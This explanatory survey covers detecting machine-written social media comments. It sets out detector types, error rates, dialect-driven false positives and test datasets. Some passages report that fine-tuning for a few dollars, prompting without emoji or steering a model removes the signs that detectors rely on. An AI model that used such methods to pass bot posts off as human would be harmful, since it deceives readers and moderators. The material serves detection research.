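# Detecting machine-written text in short, informal social media comments

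## What is being detected, and how detectors are scored

Machine-text detection means deciding whether a person or a language model chose the words of a text. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of writing to produce text, like those behind the chat assistants ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Most research has dealt with news articles, scientific papers and student essays, which, unlike social media comments, are long and mostly in standard written English. Macko, Kopal and colleagues (2024), in *MultiSocial*, a test collection of 472,097 social media texts in 22 languages, write that earlier studies left such texts aside because they are very short and their writers use slang and emoticons and ignore grammar rules.

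Moderators, the volunteers who enforce forum rules, face the problem most directly. Gilbert (2026), in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now*, writes as a moderator of AskHistorians, a Reddit forum where experts answer history questions. Besides judging expertise, its moderators now have to judge whether a poster is human. Users increasingly accuse one another of being AI, and the accused are often real people, in one case a famous historian. English learners and people with disabilities are accused disproportionately often. Gilbert concedes that the moderators have also banned real people by mistake.

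Researchers who measure machine text or trace influence campaigns face the same task in bulk, and they can leave out uncertain cases. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), a study of Reddit, counted only texts of at least 250 tokens that scored at least 0.99 on its detector. A token is a word or piece of a word that a language model reads and writes, and 250 tokens is roughly 190 English words. This rule guards against false alarms but excludes every comment of ordinary length.

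Detection also matters to public bodies, both when they write labelling rules and when they ask for public comments. *Machine Generated Text* (Crothers, Japkowicz and Viktor, 2022) describes a project that posted text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to a federal comment website until it made up half of the comments there. In another case, someone trained a model on the politics board of the forum 4chan and let it post there. At its peak, it accounted for about 10% of a day's activity on the board.

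### Wording, account and intent

People who are suspicious of a comment tend to confuse whether a language model produced the wording, whether software operates the account, and whether the poster means to deceive. Any combination of answers is possible.

| Case | Wording | Account | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| An expert writes an answer in German and has ChatGPT translate it | Machine | Person | Honest |
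| A forum's bot posts a reminder that a moderator wrote | Human | Automated | Honest |
| A paid promoter types a fake customer's praise by hand | Human | Person | Deceptive |
| A network of bots posts generated comments to look like ordinary users | Machine | Automated | Deceptive |

The example of the German expert comes from *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman, 2023), a study based on interviews with fifteen moderators of Reddit communities that restrict AI content. The moderators did not share a single definition of such content. They might mean images, text or posts by automated accounts, and some communities banned one of these while allowing the others. An AskHistorians moderator found the expert's translated answer acceptable because the knowledge in it was the expert's own. A moderator of r/WritingPrompts, where people practise writing fiction, rejected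 every use of AI. A moderator of r/news worried about accounts that used automated commenting to build up karma, Reddit's reputation points, and then tried to sway a news story.

Reddit now requires an account that behaves like a bot, for instance by writing too fast, to prove that a person is behind it, according to Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements*. Using AI to write a comment breaks no site-wide rule, though individual communities may forbid it. Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026) describes an "App" label that appears from 31 March 2026 on the profiles of accounts that openly use automation. A text detector assesses only the wording of a post, so it can't help enforce these site-wide rules. Judging the intent behind a post also requires other evidence, such as who paid for it.

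For a detector's purposes, machine-written text is text whose wording a language model produced, whoever posted it. Published definitions vary. Crothers and colleagues include any text that a machine has "produced, modified, or extended", which would cover a human comment after an automatic spelling correction. Geng and Poibeau (2025), in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, quote another definition that requires the text to be cohesive and grammatically sound, which would exclude a model's successful imitation of a slangy comment. They argue that most detectors in practice look for something narrower still, the output that models give to the most common and direct prompts.

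Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, separate how a text was produced, token by token, from which ways of producing it are acceptable. The first is a matter of fact, while the second is a rule someone has to choose, so the same text can pass under one rule and fail under another. One rule labels a whole text as AI once the share of machine-produced tokens reaches a limit, but many studies never state that limit. The limit matters in a short comment because changing two words out of eleven moves the share by 18 percentage points. Dycke and colleagues consider whole-text labels suitable for finding propaganda or bot networks, where a model usually writes everything. Such labels are much less suitable for the expert with the translation.

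A detector that does well on text straight from a model can miss most of the human text that a model has reworded. In *ARB*, Perrone and Romano (2026) took 1,800 human texts (news, stories and general web writing) and had four openly available models write new texts on the same topics and rewrite the human ones. They set each detector to wrongly flag 1% of the human texts. Fast-DetectGPT, which scores how predictable a text's words are, then flagged 91.2% of the texts that a model had written from scratch, 78.3% of those in which a model had rewritten its own earlier output, and only 30.8% of the human texts that a model had rewritten. Part of the gap between the two kinds of rewrite may arise because the models changed the human texts more heavily than their own.

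Detectors also make the opposite mistake, flagging a person's writing as AI after it has been polished or translated. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) tested Pangram, a commercial detector, on human-written reviews of scientific papers. Pangram labelled none of them as fully AI after correction with the writing aid Grammarly. When a language model polished the reviews and was told to keep the reviewer's personal style, Pangram labelled 2.42% as fully AI. It also gave that label to some reviews that had been translated out of English and back. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) raises the same concern for Arabic writers who ask a model for light corrections. If "machine-written" means that a machine produced the wording, a flag on a translated comment can be correct without giving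 a moderator a reason to remove it.

### How models produce text, and four kinds of detector

A language model writes by next-token prediction. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next; the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Entropy measures how open that choice is. After "thanks in", nearly all the probability sits on "advance" and the entropy is close to zero, whereas after "my brother" dozens of continuations are plausible and the entropy is high. Perplexity measures how surprising a finished text is to a model. For a text of N tokens it is

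perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | the tokens before it) ),

so if a model gave each token a probability of one in four, the perplexity is 4. A low value means a predictable text. The model that computes the score need not be the one that wrote the text. It may be a base model, which has learned only to continue text, or an instruction-tuned model, which developers have trained further to follow requests, as they do for chat assistants.

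Detectors come in four kinds.

- **Watermark test.** A watermark is a statistical pattern that a model's operator places in its word choices and that the holder of a secret key can test for. It is a form of provenance, meaning a record or signal of where a text came from, and it exists only where the operator has put it in.
- **Zero-shot score.** A zero-shot detector runs the text through an existing language model and computes a score from the probabilities, often a relative of perplexity. Nobody trains it on labelled examples, though someone still has to decide which scores count as suspicious.
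- **Trained classifier.** Developers show a model many texts with the labels "human" and "machine" and adjust it until it separates them. The test that matters is unseen data: texts from a source, period or generating model that was absent from the training set.
- **Style measure.** Stylometry identifies authorship from countable features of style, such as sentence length, punctuation and the frequency of common words. Applied to detection, it compares those counts with what is typical of people and of models.

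### Thresholds, error rates and AUC

Almost every detector returns a score, which a person has to turn into a decision by choosing a threshold, the score at which flagging begins. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) gives the standard definitions. For a threshold γ, the detection rate (or true-positive rate) is the probability that the detector flags a machine-written text, and the false-positive rate is the probability that it flags a human-written one. Lowering γ raises both rates.

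Take an invented detector that scores comments from 0 to 100, and test it on 100 human and 100 machine-written comments.

| Threshold | Human comments at or above it | Machine comments at or above it | False-positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1 | 20 | 1% | 20% |
| 80 | 10 | 60 | 10% | 60% |
| 60 | 20 | 85 | 20% | 85% |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% | 100% |

AUC, short for "area under the curve", summarizes the whole table as the chance that a random machine comment scores higher than a random human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The calculation compares all 10,000 pairs of machine and human comments, counting a win when the machine comment scores higher and half a win when both fall in the same score band. The 20 machine comments in the top band each beat 99 human comments and tie with one, for 99.5 wins each. The 40 in the next band get 94.5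 each, the 25 below them get 85, and the last 15 get 40. The total is 8,495 wins out of 10,000, an AUC of 0.85.

A moderator who can tolerate one false accusation per hundred human comments would catch only one in five machine comments with this detector, even though it looks decent.

AUC is the mean detection rate over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%, weighted equally, so the range from 0 to 1% counts for only 1% of the result. A detector could therefore catch no machine-written text at a 1% false-positive rate and still reach an AUC of 0.99. *Beyond Easy Wins* (2025) proposes a weighted AUC in which the weight halves with every 5-percentage-point increase in the false-positive rate, so the range from 0 to 1% counts for about 13% of the result.

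Real detectors show this effect too. *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models* (Tufts, Zhao and Li, 2024) tested seven on data that was new to all of them. Binoculars had an AUC of 0.85, the same as the invented example, but detected 58% of machine texts at a 1% false-positive rate. LogRank had an AUC of 0.78 and detected 9%, while Wild had a lower AUC of 0.68 but detected 11%. On one task, a detector had an AUC of 0.89 but a detection rate under 20%. Each task had 500 human texts, so the 1% threshold depended on only five of them, and small differences such as 9% against 11% are unreliable. The broad pattern still holds, and AUC tracked the detection rate best at false-positive rates of 40 to 60%, which are far too high for moderation.

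Results on social media texts are similar. In tests by Macko and colleagues, Fast-DetectGPT had an AUC of 0.74. They also report the F1 score, which combines the detection rate with precision (the share of flagged texts that are machine-written), averaged over the human and machine classes. With the threshold set to target 5% false positives, Fast-DetectGPT's F1 score was 0.36. The collection had seven machine texts for every human one, so this score implies a detection rate of about 29% if the false-positive rate stayed at 5% on the test texts. Some ready-made classifiers did worse than guessing, with AUCs as low as 0.35.

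The same threshold can produce very different false-positive rates on different detectors. *Who Writes What* (2025) reproduces figures from RAID, a large benchmark of human and machine texts, that show this for round-number thresholds. At a threshold of 0.5, GLTR flagged 99.3% of human texts, while Binoculars flagged none. At 0.95, GLTR flagged only 0.05%, but LLMDet still flagged 75.3%. A moderator therefore can't interpret a score of 0.95 until someone has measured how often that detector scores human comments that high. Even a known false-positive rate isn't enough to judge how far to trust a flag, because precision, the share of flagged comments that are machine-written, also depends on the base rate, the share of all comments in the stream that are machine-written.

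### Four comments

The four comments below are inventions, written to show typical difficulties; no real user posted them.

- **(A)** "nah this album slaps fr, no skips 😭"
- **(B)** "he been told yall that, ion know why folks still arguing"
- **(C)** "bhai update ke baad phone itna slow ho gaya, kya karu"
- **(D)** "Great point! I totally agree with this 🙌"

Comment A praises every track on the album. "Fr" stands for "for real", and the crying face marks strong feeling, not sadness. The comment illustrates register, the way of writing that goes with a situation, such as a group chat or a news report.

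Comment B is in a dialect, a variety of a language tied to a region or social group, with its own grammar and vocabulary. It uses features that linguists have documented in African American English. "Been told" means the telling happened long ago, "ion" is a phonetic spelling of "I don't", and the dialect allows "folks still arguing" without "are". In standard English, the comment would read, "He told you all that long ago, and I don't know why people are still arguing."

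Comment C is a question about what to do with a phone that has become very slow since an update. It shows code-mixing, the use of two or more languages within one message. The comment is in Hindi, written in Latin letters, with the English words "update", "phone" and "slow" used inside Hindi grammar.

None of the comments has more than eleven words. The human texts that Perrone and Romano used had at least 150 words, and those of Tufts and colleagues had at least 150 tokens, or 500 for most tasks, so the detection rates above come from texts more than ten times as long as these comments. Comment D is also hard to classify for a reason unrelated to dialect or slang. A person and a model could both write exactly the same comment, and any detector that reads only the text must give both copies the same score.

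## How people write in comments, and how language models imitate it

Comments A, B and C depart from edited English and Hindi in regular ways that linguists can describe. Most language software takes edited writing as the norm, so it can treat a comment that follows other rules as unusual, whether a person or a machine wrote it. Language models also produce regular patterns when they imitate commenters, and a detector that uses only the text has to distinguish these patterns from the rules people follow.

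### Register and audience

In 1988, the linguist Douglas Biber published a way to measure differences in register. He counted 67 features of grammar and vocabulary in each text, grouped the features that tend to rise and fall together, and treated each group as a dimension along which texts vary.

*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) describes Biber's six dimensions of stylistic variation. The one that matters most for comments runs from involved to informational writing. Involved writing has many first- and second-person pronouns, contractions, present-tense verbs and private verbs (verbs for inner states, such as "think" and "believe"). Informational writing has many nouns, prepositions and long words. A chat between friends falls near the involved end, and a scientific abstract falls near the informational end. Other languages need their own analysis. The Czech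 one uses 137 features and has eight dimensions.

People also change their style to suit their audience. The writer of comment B might put "He told you that weeks ago" in an email to an employer. In *Stylistic variation on the Donald Trump Twitter account*, Clarke and Grieve (2019) identified four styles from grammatical features that occur together in tweets posted between 2009 and 2018. They call the styles conversational, campaigning, engaged and advisory, and found that the mix shifted with the goals of Trump and his team. Staff also wrote for the account, so a change of writer could explain part of the shift.

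Feature counts work better on long texts than on comments. *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing* (2026) expresses Biber's features as rates per 1,000 tokens. In an eleven-word comment, a single "I" gives a rate of 91 per 1,000 words, and no "I" gives a rate of zero. The same study leaves out the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total, because it depends strongly on text length. None of the four sample comments repeats a word, so all four have a ratio of 1, the maximum.

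### Why dialect forms are not errors

The best-studied dialect in this research is African American English, which *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025) describes as a grammatically patterned variety that many, but not all, African Americans use. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, looked for it in 59.2 million tweets from 2013 with location data. They matched the tweets to census figures for the writers' neighbourhoods and fitted a statistical model of which words go with which neighbourhoods. They collected 830,000 tweets by users whose vocabulary the model linked to African American neighbourhoods, and 7.3 million by users whose vocabulary it linked to white ones. Neighbourhood is only a rough stand-in for dialect, so they checked the result against what linguists already knew.

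One check used 31 respellings that earlier studies had tied to African American pronunciation. All but one were at least as likely in the African American vocabulary as elsewhere, and 13 were at least 100 times as likely. "Iont", for "I don't", was 931 times as likely, and "talmbout", for "talking about", was 810 times as likely. The exception was "brotha", which seems to have passed into general use. People who use these spellings write the words as they are spoken. "Iont" leaves out the "d" that speakers drop, and "ion" in comment B also leaves out the "t".

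Another check used grammar. Habitual "be", as in "I be tripping", was 12 times as common in the African American tweets as in the white ones. "Gone" or "gon" for the future was 14 times as common, and "done" for a completed action was 9 times as common. The tweets in these samples averaged 9.4 tokens, so these forms appear in texts as short as the sample comments.

A form is systematic if speakers follow a rule that allows some sentences and excludes others. In African American English, "he be working" means that he works regularly and "he working" means that he is working now, so "he be working right now" breaks a rule. Speakers can leave out "are" where standard English allows the contraction "they're", as in comment B, but not where it doesn't, as in "I don't know where they are". Negative concord, as in "I don't never have no problems", marks negation on several words, much as standard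 Spanish does in "no tengo nada".

Language models nonetheless mark down writing in African American English. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), 19 models rated texts in that dialect and in standard English, and all 19 gave the African American English texts lower scores for professional tone and for how educated the writer seemed. The study calls the dialect "fully rule-governed" and finds no linguistic basis for the lower scores.

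Researchers who build language software call this kind of online writing "bad language", which *What to do about bad language on the internet* (Eisenstein, 2013) defines as text that "defies our expectations about vocabulary, spelling, and syntax". The paper reviews two ways to handle it. Normalization rewrites the text in standard form before analysis, and domain adaptation adjusts the software to the text. Normalization is a poor choice for detection because it changes the wording a detector is supposed to judge, for example by replacing "ion" with "I don't".

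### Emoji and punctuation as tone

In conversation, a speaker's voice and face show how to take a remark. In comments, spelling, punctuation and emoji partly replace these cues. Many people read a full stop after a one-word reply as cold, because sending the message already marks its end. Writers use capitals and repeated letters for emphasis.

Blodgett and colleagues noticed that "thoe", a respelling of "though", often expresses emphasis rather than contrast, as in "Girl Madison outfit THOE". The respelling let them find this use, which would be hard to pick out among the many ordinary uses of "though".

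We can learn little about emoji from research on dialect, because researchers often delete them. Blodgett and colleagues removed emoji before testing language-identification software because they had unintended effects on its results. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), which reuses their tweets, strips out every character outside the basic English set, including emoji.

### Comments A to C, feature by feature

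A language model gives a low probability to a word that rarely followed similar words in its training data. According to *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (2017), language software typically learned from traditional written sources, which differ from social media text and even more from dialect on social media. Today's large models are also trained on a great deal of social media text, including slang and dialect, but *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* finds that a large gap in predictability remains.

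The study took 17,479 tweets of at least ten words from Blodgett and colleagues' collection and had a Gemini model translate each into standard English. It then split each text into an opening and a continuation and measured how well six openly available models predicted the continuation. All six predicted the standard version better, even after an opening in African American English. On the test set, perplexity ranged from 68 to 143 for the African American English continuations and from 16 to 56 for the standard ones, a ratio of 2.4 to 5.1 depending on the model. The preference for standard English was strongest in texts with negative concord.

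These figures probably overstate the effect of dialect. People wrote the African American tweets, but a language model wrote the standard versions, and models tend to assign higher probability to machine-written text. The gap therefore reflects both dialect and the difference between human and machine wording. The results were also less uniform when the researchers asked the models directly which continuation fitted an African American opening. Phi-4 chose the standard one 59.9% of the time, but Gemma 3 chose the African American one 63.4% of the time.

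Nobody has measured the three sample comments, but their features suggest where a model trained mostly on edited text would give low probabilities.

**Comment A** is "nah this album slaps fr, no skips 😭". "Nah" adds emphasis here rather than answering a question. "Slaps" usually needs an object, and edited text rarely uses it to describe an album. "Fr" is an abbreviation that can follow almost any claim, and "no skips" has no verb. The comment starts in lower case and ends with an emoji instead of a full stop. All of this is common in recent comments about music, so a current model would probably predict most of it well. An older model would not, because slang changes faster than models are updated.

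Comment B reads "he been told yall that, ion know why folks still arguing". In speech, stressing "been" signals that the telling happened long ago. Writing doesn't show the stress, so a reader who doesn't know the construction may take it for a mistyped "he's been told". "Yall" lacks its apostrophe and is a plural "you", for which standard English has no separate word. "Ion" means "I don't" here, but it is also the ordinary word for a charged particle, so the model receives a familiar spelling whose usual meaning makes no sense in this sentence. "Are" is missing before "still arguing". The comment therefore has four features that are unlikely in edited text, in only eleven words.

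Software that analyses grammar also has trouble with such sentences. Blodgett and colleagues tested SyntaxNet, a program that labels the grammatical relations between words. It found 80.4% of the relations they checked in tweets from the white group and 64.0% in tweets from the African American group. The software's mistakes affect any style measure that depends on it.

**Comment C** is "bhai update ke baad phone itna slow ho gaya, kya karu". The verb comes last in each clause, as Hindi requires. "Ke baad" ("after") follows its noun, so "update ke baad" means "after the update". Hindi speakers regularly combine English adjectives with "ho gaya" ("became"), and "gaya" has a masculine ending because "phone" is masculine in Hindi. Hindi in Latin letters has no official spelling, so "karu" is also written "karun" or "karoon". A model that has seen little Hindi written this way would give low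 probabilities to most of the words. The English ones would be hard to predict too, since "itna" ("so") doesn't help a model predict "slow" if the model hasn't learned what "itna" means.

Comment C could also fail before a detector scores it, because many systems first identify a message's language and discard or redirect it on that basis. Blodgett and colleagues found that langid.py, a widely used language identifier, classed 13.2% of the African American tweets as not English, against 7.6% of the white ones. They read 300 of the tweets that langid.py and Twitter's own software had classed this way, and only three were clearly in another language. A code-mixed comment is harder still, because no single language label is correct.

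### How model-written posts differ

*When Detection Fails* (Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2025) compares 11,000 human tweets on eleven contested topics, including abortion, Brexit and the war in Ukraine, with tweets that language models wrote on the same topics. The human tweets were all posted before March 2022, to limit the risk that a model had written some of them. OpenAI's GPT-4o summarized the topic and stance of each tweet, and a model then wrote a new tweet from the summary "in casual, social media style".

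They report each difference on a scale from −1 to +1. Take every possible pair of one machine post and one human post. The score R is the share of pairs in which the machine post has more of a feature, minus the share in which the human post has more. R converts directly into the AUC of a detector that uses only that feature:

AUC = (1 + R) / 2,

with the minus sign dropped where the machine posts have less of the feature, since the detector can then flag low counts.

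| Feature | R for GPT-4o | AUC of that feature alone | R after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji | +0.92 | 0.96 | +0.05 |
| Length in characters | +0.60 | 0.80 | +0.08 |
| Contractions | +0.39 | 0.70 | −0.02 |
| Hashtags | +0.26 | 0.63 | −0.29 |
| Adverbs | +0.26 | 0.63 | +0.05 |
| Private verbs | +0.25 | 0.63 | +0.06 |
| First-person pronouns | +0.21 | 0.61 | −0.03 |
| Links | −0.38 | 0.69 | −0.07 |
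| Mentions of other users | −0.47 | 0.74 | +0.11 |

With this one prompt, counting emoji would have separated GPT-4o's tweets from human ones almost perfectly, but anyone can defeat this test by asking for a tweet without emoji.

Dawkins and colleagues suspect that their software undercounted human contractions because it missed those written without an apostrophe, as in "I cant believe it". Many of the human tweets came from collections that other researchers had gathered by searching for particular hashtags, so the hashtag figures reflect those searches as well as the writers' habits.

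Length also affects other features. GPT-4o's tweets averaged about 210 characters and those of the smaller Llama 3 8B about 270, compared with 140 for people's tweets. Llama's tweets had a clearly lower type-token ratio, but longer texts generally repeat more words.

When prompted to be casual, the models overshot, using more private verbs, contractions and first-person pronouns in their tweets than people did. This puts their tweets nearer the involved end of Biber's scale, whereas earlier studies of formal text had found models denser and more impersonal than people. Part of the effect came from a few set phrases, such as "Can't believe", which Llama 3 8B used to open many tweets. Models can also be less involved than people, depending on what they imitate. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) compared model-written conversation with transcripts of British speech and found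 that every model it tested was less involved than the speakers.

The models hardly ever swore, so a tweet with a swear word was almost always written by a person, but only about 3.5% of the human tweets contained one. GPT-4o used less internet slang than people, while the Llama models used more, and used different terms. Llama 3 8B favoured "ppl" and "omg", while people wrote "lol" and "u".

Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the desired writing, removes most of these signs. Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned models on 2,000 tweets about unrelated topics, which cost about $26 for GPT-4o and 30 cents for Llama 3 8B. Most differences in the table then fell below 0.1, which they treat as negligible, and the fine-tuned models swore about as often as people. Their best detector's accuracy fell from 99.9% to 71.6%.

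Replies are closer to ordinary comments than stand-alone tweets are. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine openly available models write one-sentence replies in the style of particular users of X, Bluesky and Reddit. They then trained a classifier on countable features to see which ones distinguished the models' replies from people's. A toxicity score, which rises with insults and hostility, was among the most useful features on all three platforms. The numbers of hashtags and emoji also mattered on X, while reply length and word length mattered more on Reddit and Bluesky. The models also differed from people in how much positive emotion, affection and optimism they expressed.

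In these tests, base models wrote more human-like replies than instruction-tuned models. This suggests part of the machine style comes from the training that makes chat assistants helpful and polite. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model's replies were no more human-like than those of the small models.

Pagan and colleagues also tried to make the replies more convincing. Describing the user's personality in the prompt had little effect, but adding ten of the user's real replies helped, as did adding relevant older posts. With these additions, emoji and hashtags lost most of their value for detection, and average word length became the most useful feature on every platform. Toxicity remained useful and became more important on X and Reddit. A detector that counts hostility as evidence of a human writer could therefore be more likely to mistake a friendly person for a machine.

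Münker, Schwager and colleagues (2026), in *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset*, found a similar tone in German as well as English. They gave Qwen3 8B, a small model, three of a user's earlier replies on X and asked for the next. The model's replies expressed positive emotion more often than the real ones and used conjunctions differently. After fine-tuning on 5,000 examples per language, its replies were closer to the real ones on every comparison. When they grouped posts by meaning, the similarity between model and human replies in German rose from 0.80 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match.

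*Machines in the Crowd?* found that Reddit comments its detector flagged as machine-written showed more warmth and more praise or respect for others than the rest. The study covers only long comments, and because the sample was selected by the detector, a tendency to flag warm, polished writing would produce the same result.

Human readers miss much of this. Dawkins and colleagues recruited 250 people on Amazon's crowd-work site to judge tweets. These judges were right 61.2% of the time for GPT-4o's tweets and 53.9% of the time for those of its fine-tuned version, where guessing would give 50%. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people who were shown whole Reddit discussions often mistook the models' discussions for human ones. Classifiers mostly pick up small shifts in frequency, which are hard to see in any single post.

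### Models writing in dialect

A model asked only for a comment usually writes standard English, so a machine-written comment in dialect normally means that someone asked for the dialect. In *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, Dunlap and McCoy (2026) asked three models from 2024 for tweets in African American English, 250 at a time and about 187,500 per model. They counted seven grammatical features and compared the results with 110,000 tweets from the collection by Blodgett and colleagues. The table shows how often the five most common features occurred per 10,000 sentences.

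| Feature | Example | People | Gemma 2 | Llama 3 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ain't" | I ain't doing all that | 242 | 202 | 881 | 116 |
| Missing "is" or "are" | Your mama a weight-lifter | 255 | 98 | 254 | 255 |
| Negative concord | I don't never have no problems | 250 | 72 | 267 | 205 |
| Habitual "be" | He be doing too much | 44 | 36 | 4 | 88 |
| Completed "done" | I done lost my wallet | 14 | 13 | 66 | 3 |

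The three models do not share a single bias. Llama 3 used "ain't" 3.6 times as often as people did and habitual "be" a tenth as often, while GPT-4o mini used "ain't" half as often and habitual "be" twice as often. A detector trained on one model's version of the dialect would therefore learn little about another's.

Matching totals can also hide differences. Overall, Llama 3 and GPT-4o mini left out "is" or "are" about as often as people did, but never after "he" or "she", where people often left it out.

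Errors in the counting software matter more when a feature is rare. In a hand check on interview transcripts, the program that looks for a missing "is" or "are" misclassified about 4% of sentences, while it found the feature in only 2.5% of tweet sentences. The counts for negative concord have a similar problem. The program for "ain't" made no mistakes in the check, so that row is the most reliable.

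Native speakers also notice the difference. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, three native speakers on the research team judged how models continued 200 openings in African American English, without knowing which version of a model had written each continuation. They called 35.2% of the unmodified models' continuations exaggerated. That share fell to 5.1% when the researchers steered the models, which means adding a fixed adjustment to a model's internal calculations as it writes, without retraining it. Overdone dialect may be a useful sign of machine writing today, but someone who controls the model can remove much of it with little effort.

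### Which detector signals each feature disturbs

The entries below on spelling, grammar, emoji and language identification are based on the measurements above, and the others on how each kind of detector works.

| Feature | Example | Signal it disturbs | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respelling that follows speech | "ion", "yall", "karu" | Perplexity; counts of contractions and spelling | Perplexity rises, and software misses contractions without an apostrophe |
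| Dialect grammar | "been told", "folks still arguing" | Perplexity; style measures that count grammar | Perplexity rises, and software mislabels the grammar |
| New slang and abbreviations | "slaps", "fr" | Perplexity; trained classifiers | The score depends on how recent the scoring model or the training examples are |
| Emoji | "😭" | Trained classifiers; style counts | A person who uses many emoji resembles GPT-4o's default style, and a fine-tuned model no longer does |
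| Code-mixing | "phone itna slow ho gaya" | Language identification; perplexity | The system may discard the comment or send it to the wrong detector |
| Change of style for an audience | Comment B's writer in a work email | Comparison with a person's earlier posts | The same person can look like a different author |
| Stock phrases | "Great point!" | Watermark tests; perplexity | The model has few words to choose from, so a watermark has little room, and a person's comment is as predictable as a machine's |
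| Very short length | All four comments | Style rates; type-token ratio; watermark tests | One word changes a rate by 90 or more per 1,000, and the type-token ratio is often 1 for people and models alike |

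## Collecting test comments whose authorship is known

To measure how often a detector is right, researchers need comments whose authorship they already know, but they can rarely be certain who wrote a comment copied from a website. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, had this problem even with a strong clue. ChatGPT's refusals often contained the phrase "as an AI language model", so they searched Twitter for it and found 12,226 tweets by 9,112 accounts. They checked 100 of the accounts by hand and judged that 76 probably belonged to people who were posting or sharing ChatGPT's answers. Those answers were machine-written, but the rest of what these people posted probably was not. Yang and Menczer also examined the 250 accounts with the highest detector scores in a random sample of Twitter. Only a few looked suspicious, and they could not confirm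 that any of those used a language model.

Researchers collect comments of known authorship by taking human posts from before language models were in common use, generating machine posts themselves, or looking for bots whose operators revealed that they were bots. All of these methods produce test comments that differ from those a moderator sees today.

### Human posts from before ChatGPT

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so any ordinary post from well before then is almost certainly human-written. Macko and colleagues took the human posts in MultiSocial from six existing collections, which cover Telegram, Twitter, Discord, WhatsApp and Gab, a network known for hostile posts. All the posts predate 2022, and most predate 2020. One of the two Twitter collections dates from 2009.

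The drawback of this certainty is that the language is old. Hardly anyone in 2009 would have written comment A ("nah this album slaps fr, no skips 😭"), so a false-positive rate measured on old tweets may not hold for people who write that way now. A difference in dates can also reveal which posts are machine-written. If the human posts are from 2018 and the machine posts from 2023, only the machine posts can mention ChatGPT.

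A late cut-off can let machine-written text into the human sample. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) used Reddit posts from no later than October 2018, but Telegram chats downloaded in April 2025 with their full history. They acknowledge that some of the "human" Telegram messages may come from automated accounts. Even a little contamination matters at strict thresholds. If 1% of the messages labelled human were machine-written, a perfect detector would appear to have a false-positive rate of 1%.

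### Machine posts made to order

When researchers generate the machine posts themselves, they know that a model wrote them. They also have to choose the model, the prompt and the subject, and a detector's score depends on those choices.

Macko and colleagues tried three ways of generating machine-written posts on a small sample. When they showed a model ten human posts and asked for a similar one, some models misunderstood the task, and the new posts no longer had individual human counterparts. When they gave a model two long words from a human post to build on, the results strayed from the subject. When they asked for a paraphrase, the results stayed too close to the original, so they paraphrased three times, feeding each version back in. Overlap with the original, measured from 0 to 1, was 0.32 after one round, 0.13 after three and 0.09 after five.

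They did this with seven models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini, for up to 1,300 human posts per language and platform. After cleaning, about 58,000 human and 414,000 machine texts remained. Platform coverage is uneven across languages. For instance, all the Chinese, Greek and Ukrainian training texts come from Telegram, so a detector trained on them can't separate features of the language from features of the platform.

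The larger limitation is that every machine text in MultiSocial was made from a person's post, so it keeps the post's subject and much of its message, as a rewritten comment would. Someone running a network of bots would more likely ask a model to join a conversation.

Trokhymovych and colleagues therefore had models impersonate particular users. They chose 20 Reddit communities and 16 Telegram chats, and in each they sampled up to 200 people who had taken part in at least 15 discussions.

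1. They set aside the newest half of the person's discussions, up to 20, for the imitation.
2. A language model read up to ten of the older ones and wrote a short profile with the person's languages and the topics they liked or disliked.
3. Gemma 3n, a small model, or the much larger Qwen3 235B received the profile and a discussion, and wrote a reply at the point where the person had replied, in about the same number of words.
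4. Each model did this twice, once with five of the person's older discussions on similar subjects as examples and once without.

The resulting dataset contains 73,521 real messages by 6,326 people in 17 languages, and 263,594 pairs of a real message and an imitation. It better represents a bot that poses as an ordinary user, but it covers only people who post often, mostly in popular communities about news, politics and finance, and it uses only two language models. The researchers also did not fine-tune those models, and Dawkins and colleagues found with tweets that fine-tuning removes many of the remaining signs of machine writing.

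Most of the languages in both datasets are European. *MAGA-Bench* (2026) adds user comments from Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site, and reviews from the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu. It gives the model the title of a Weibo article along with each comment, to show what people are reacting to.

### Bots that gave themselves away

Some operators say openly that their accounts are automated. *TweepFake* (Fagni, Falchi and colleagues, 2021) contains 25,572 tweets, half of them by 23 bots whose Twitter profiles or program code mentioned generated text. The other half come from the 17 real accounts that the bots imitated. The two halves are therefore fairly well matched in subject and style, and the bots really did post their tweets.

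The TweepFake dataset is now mainly of historical interest. GPT-2 generated only 29% of its bot tweets, and most of the others came from older methods such as Markov chains, which pick each word at random from the words that followed the previous one in the training text. The dataset does show that generated text was on Twitter well before ChatGPT, so a pre-ChatGPT date is strong evidence of a human author but not proof.

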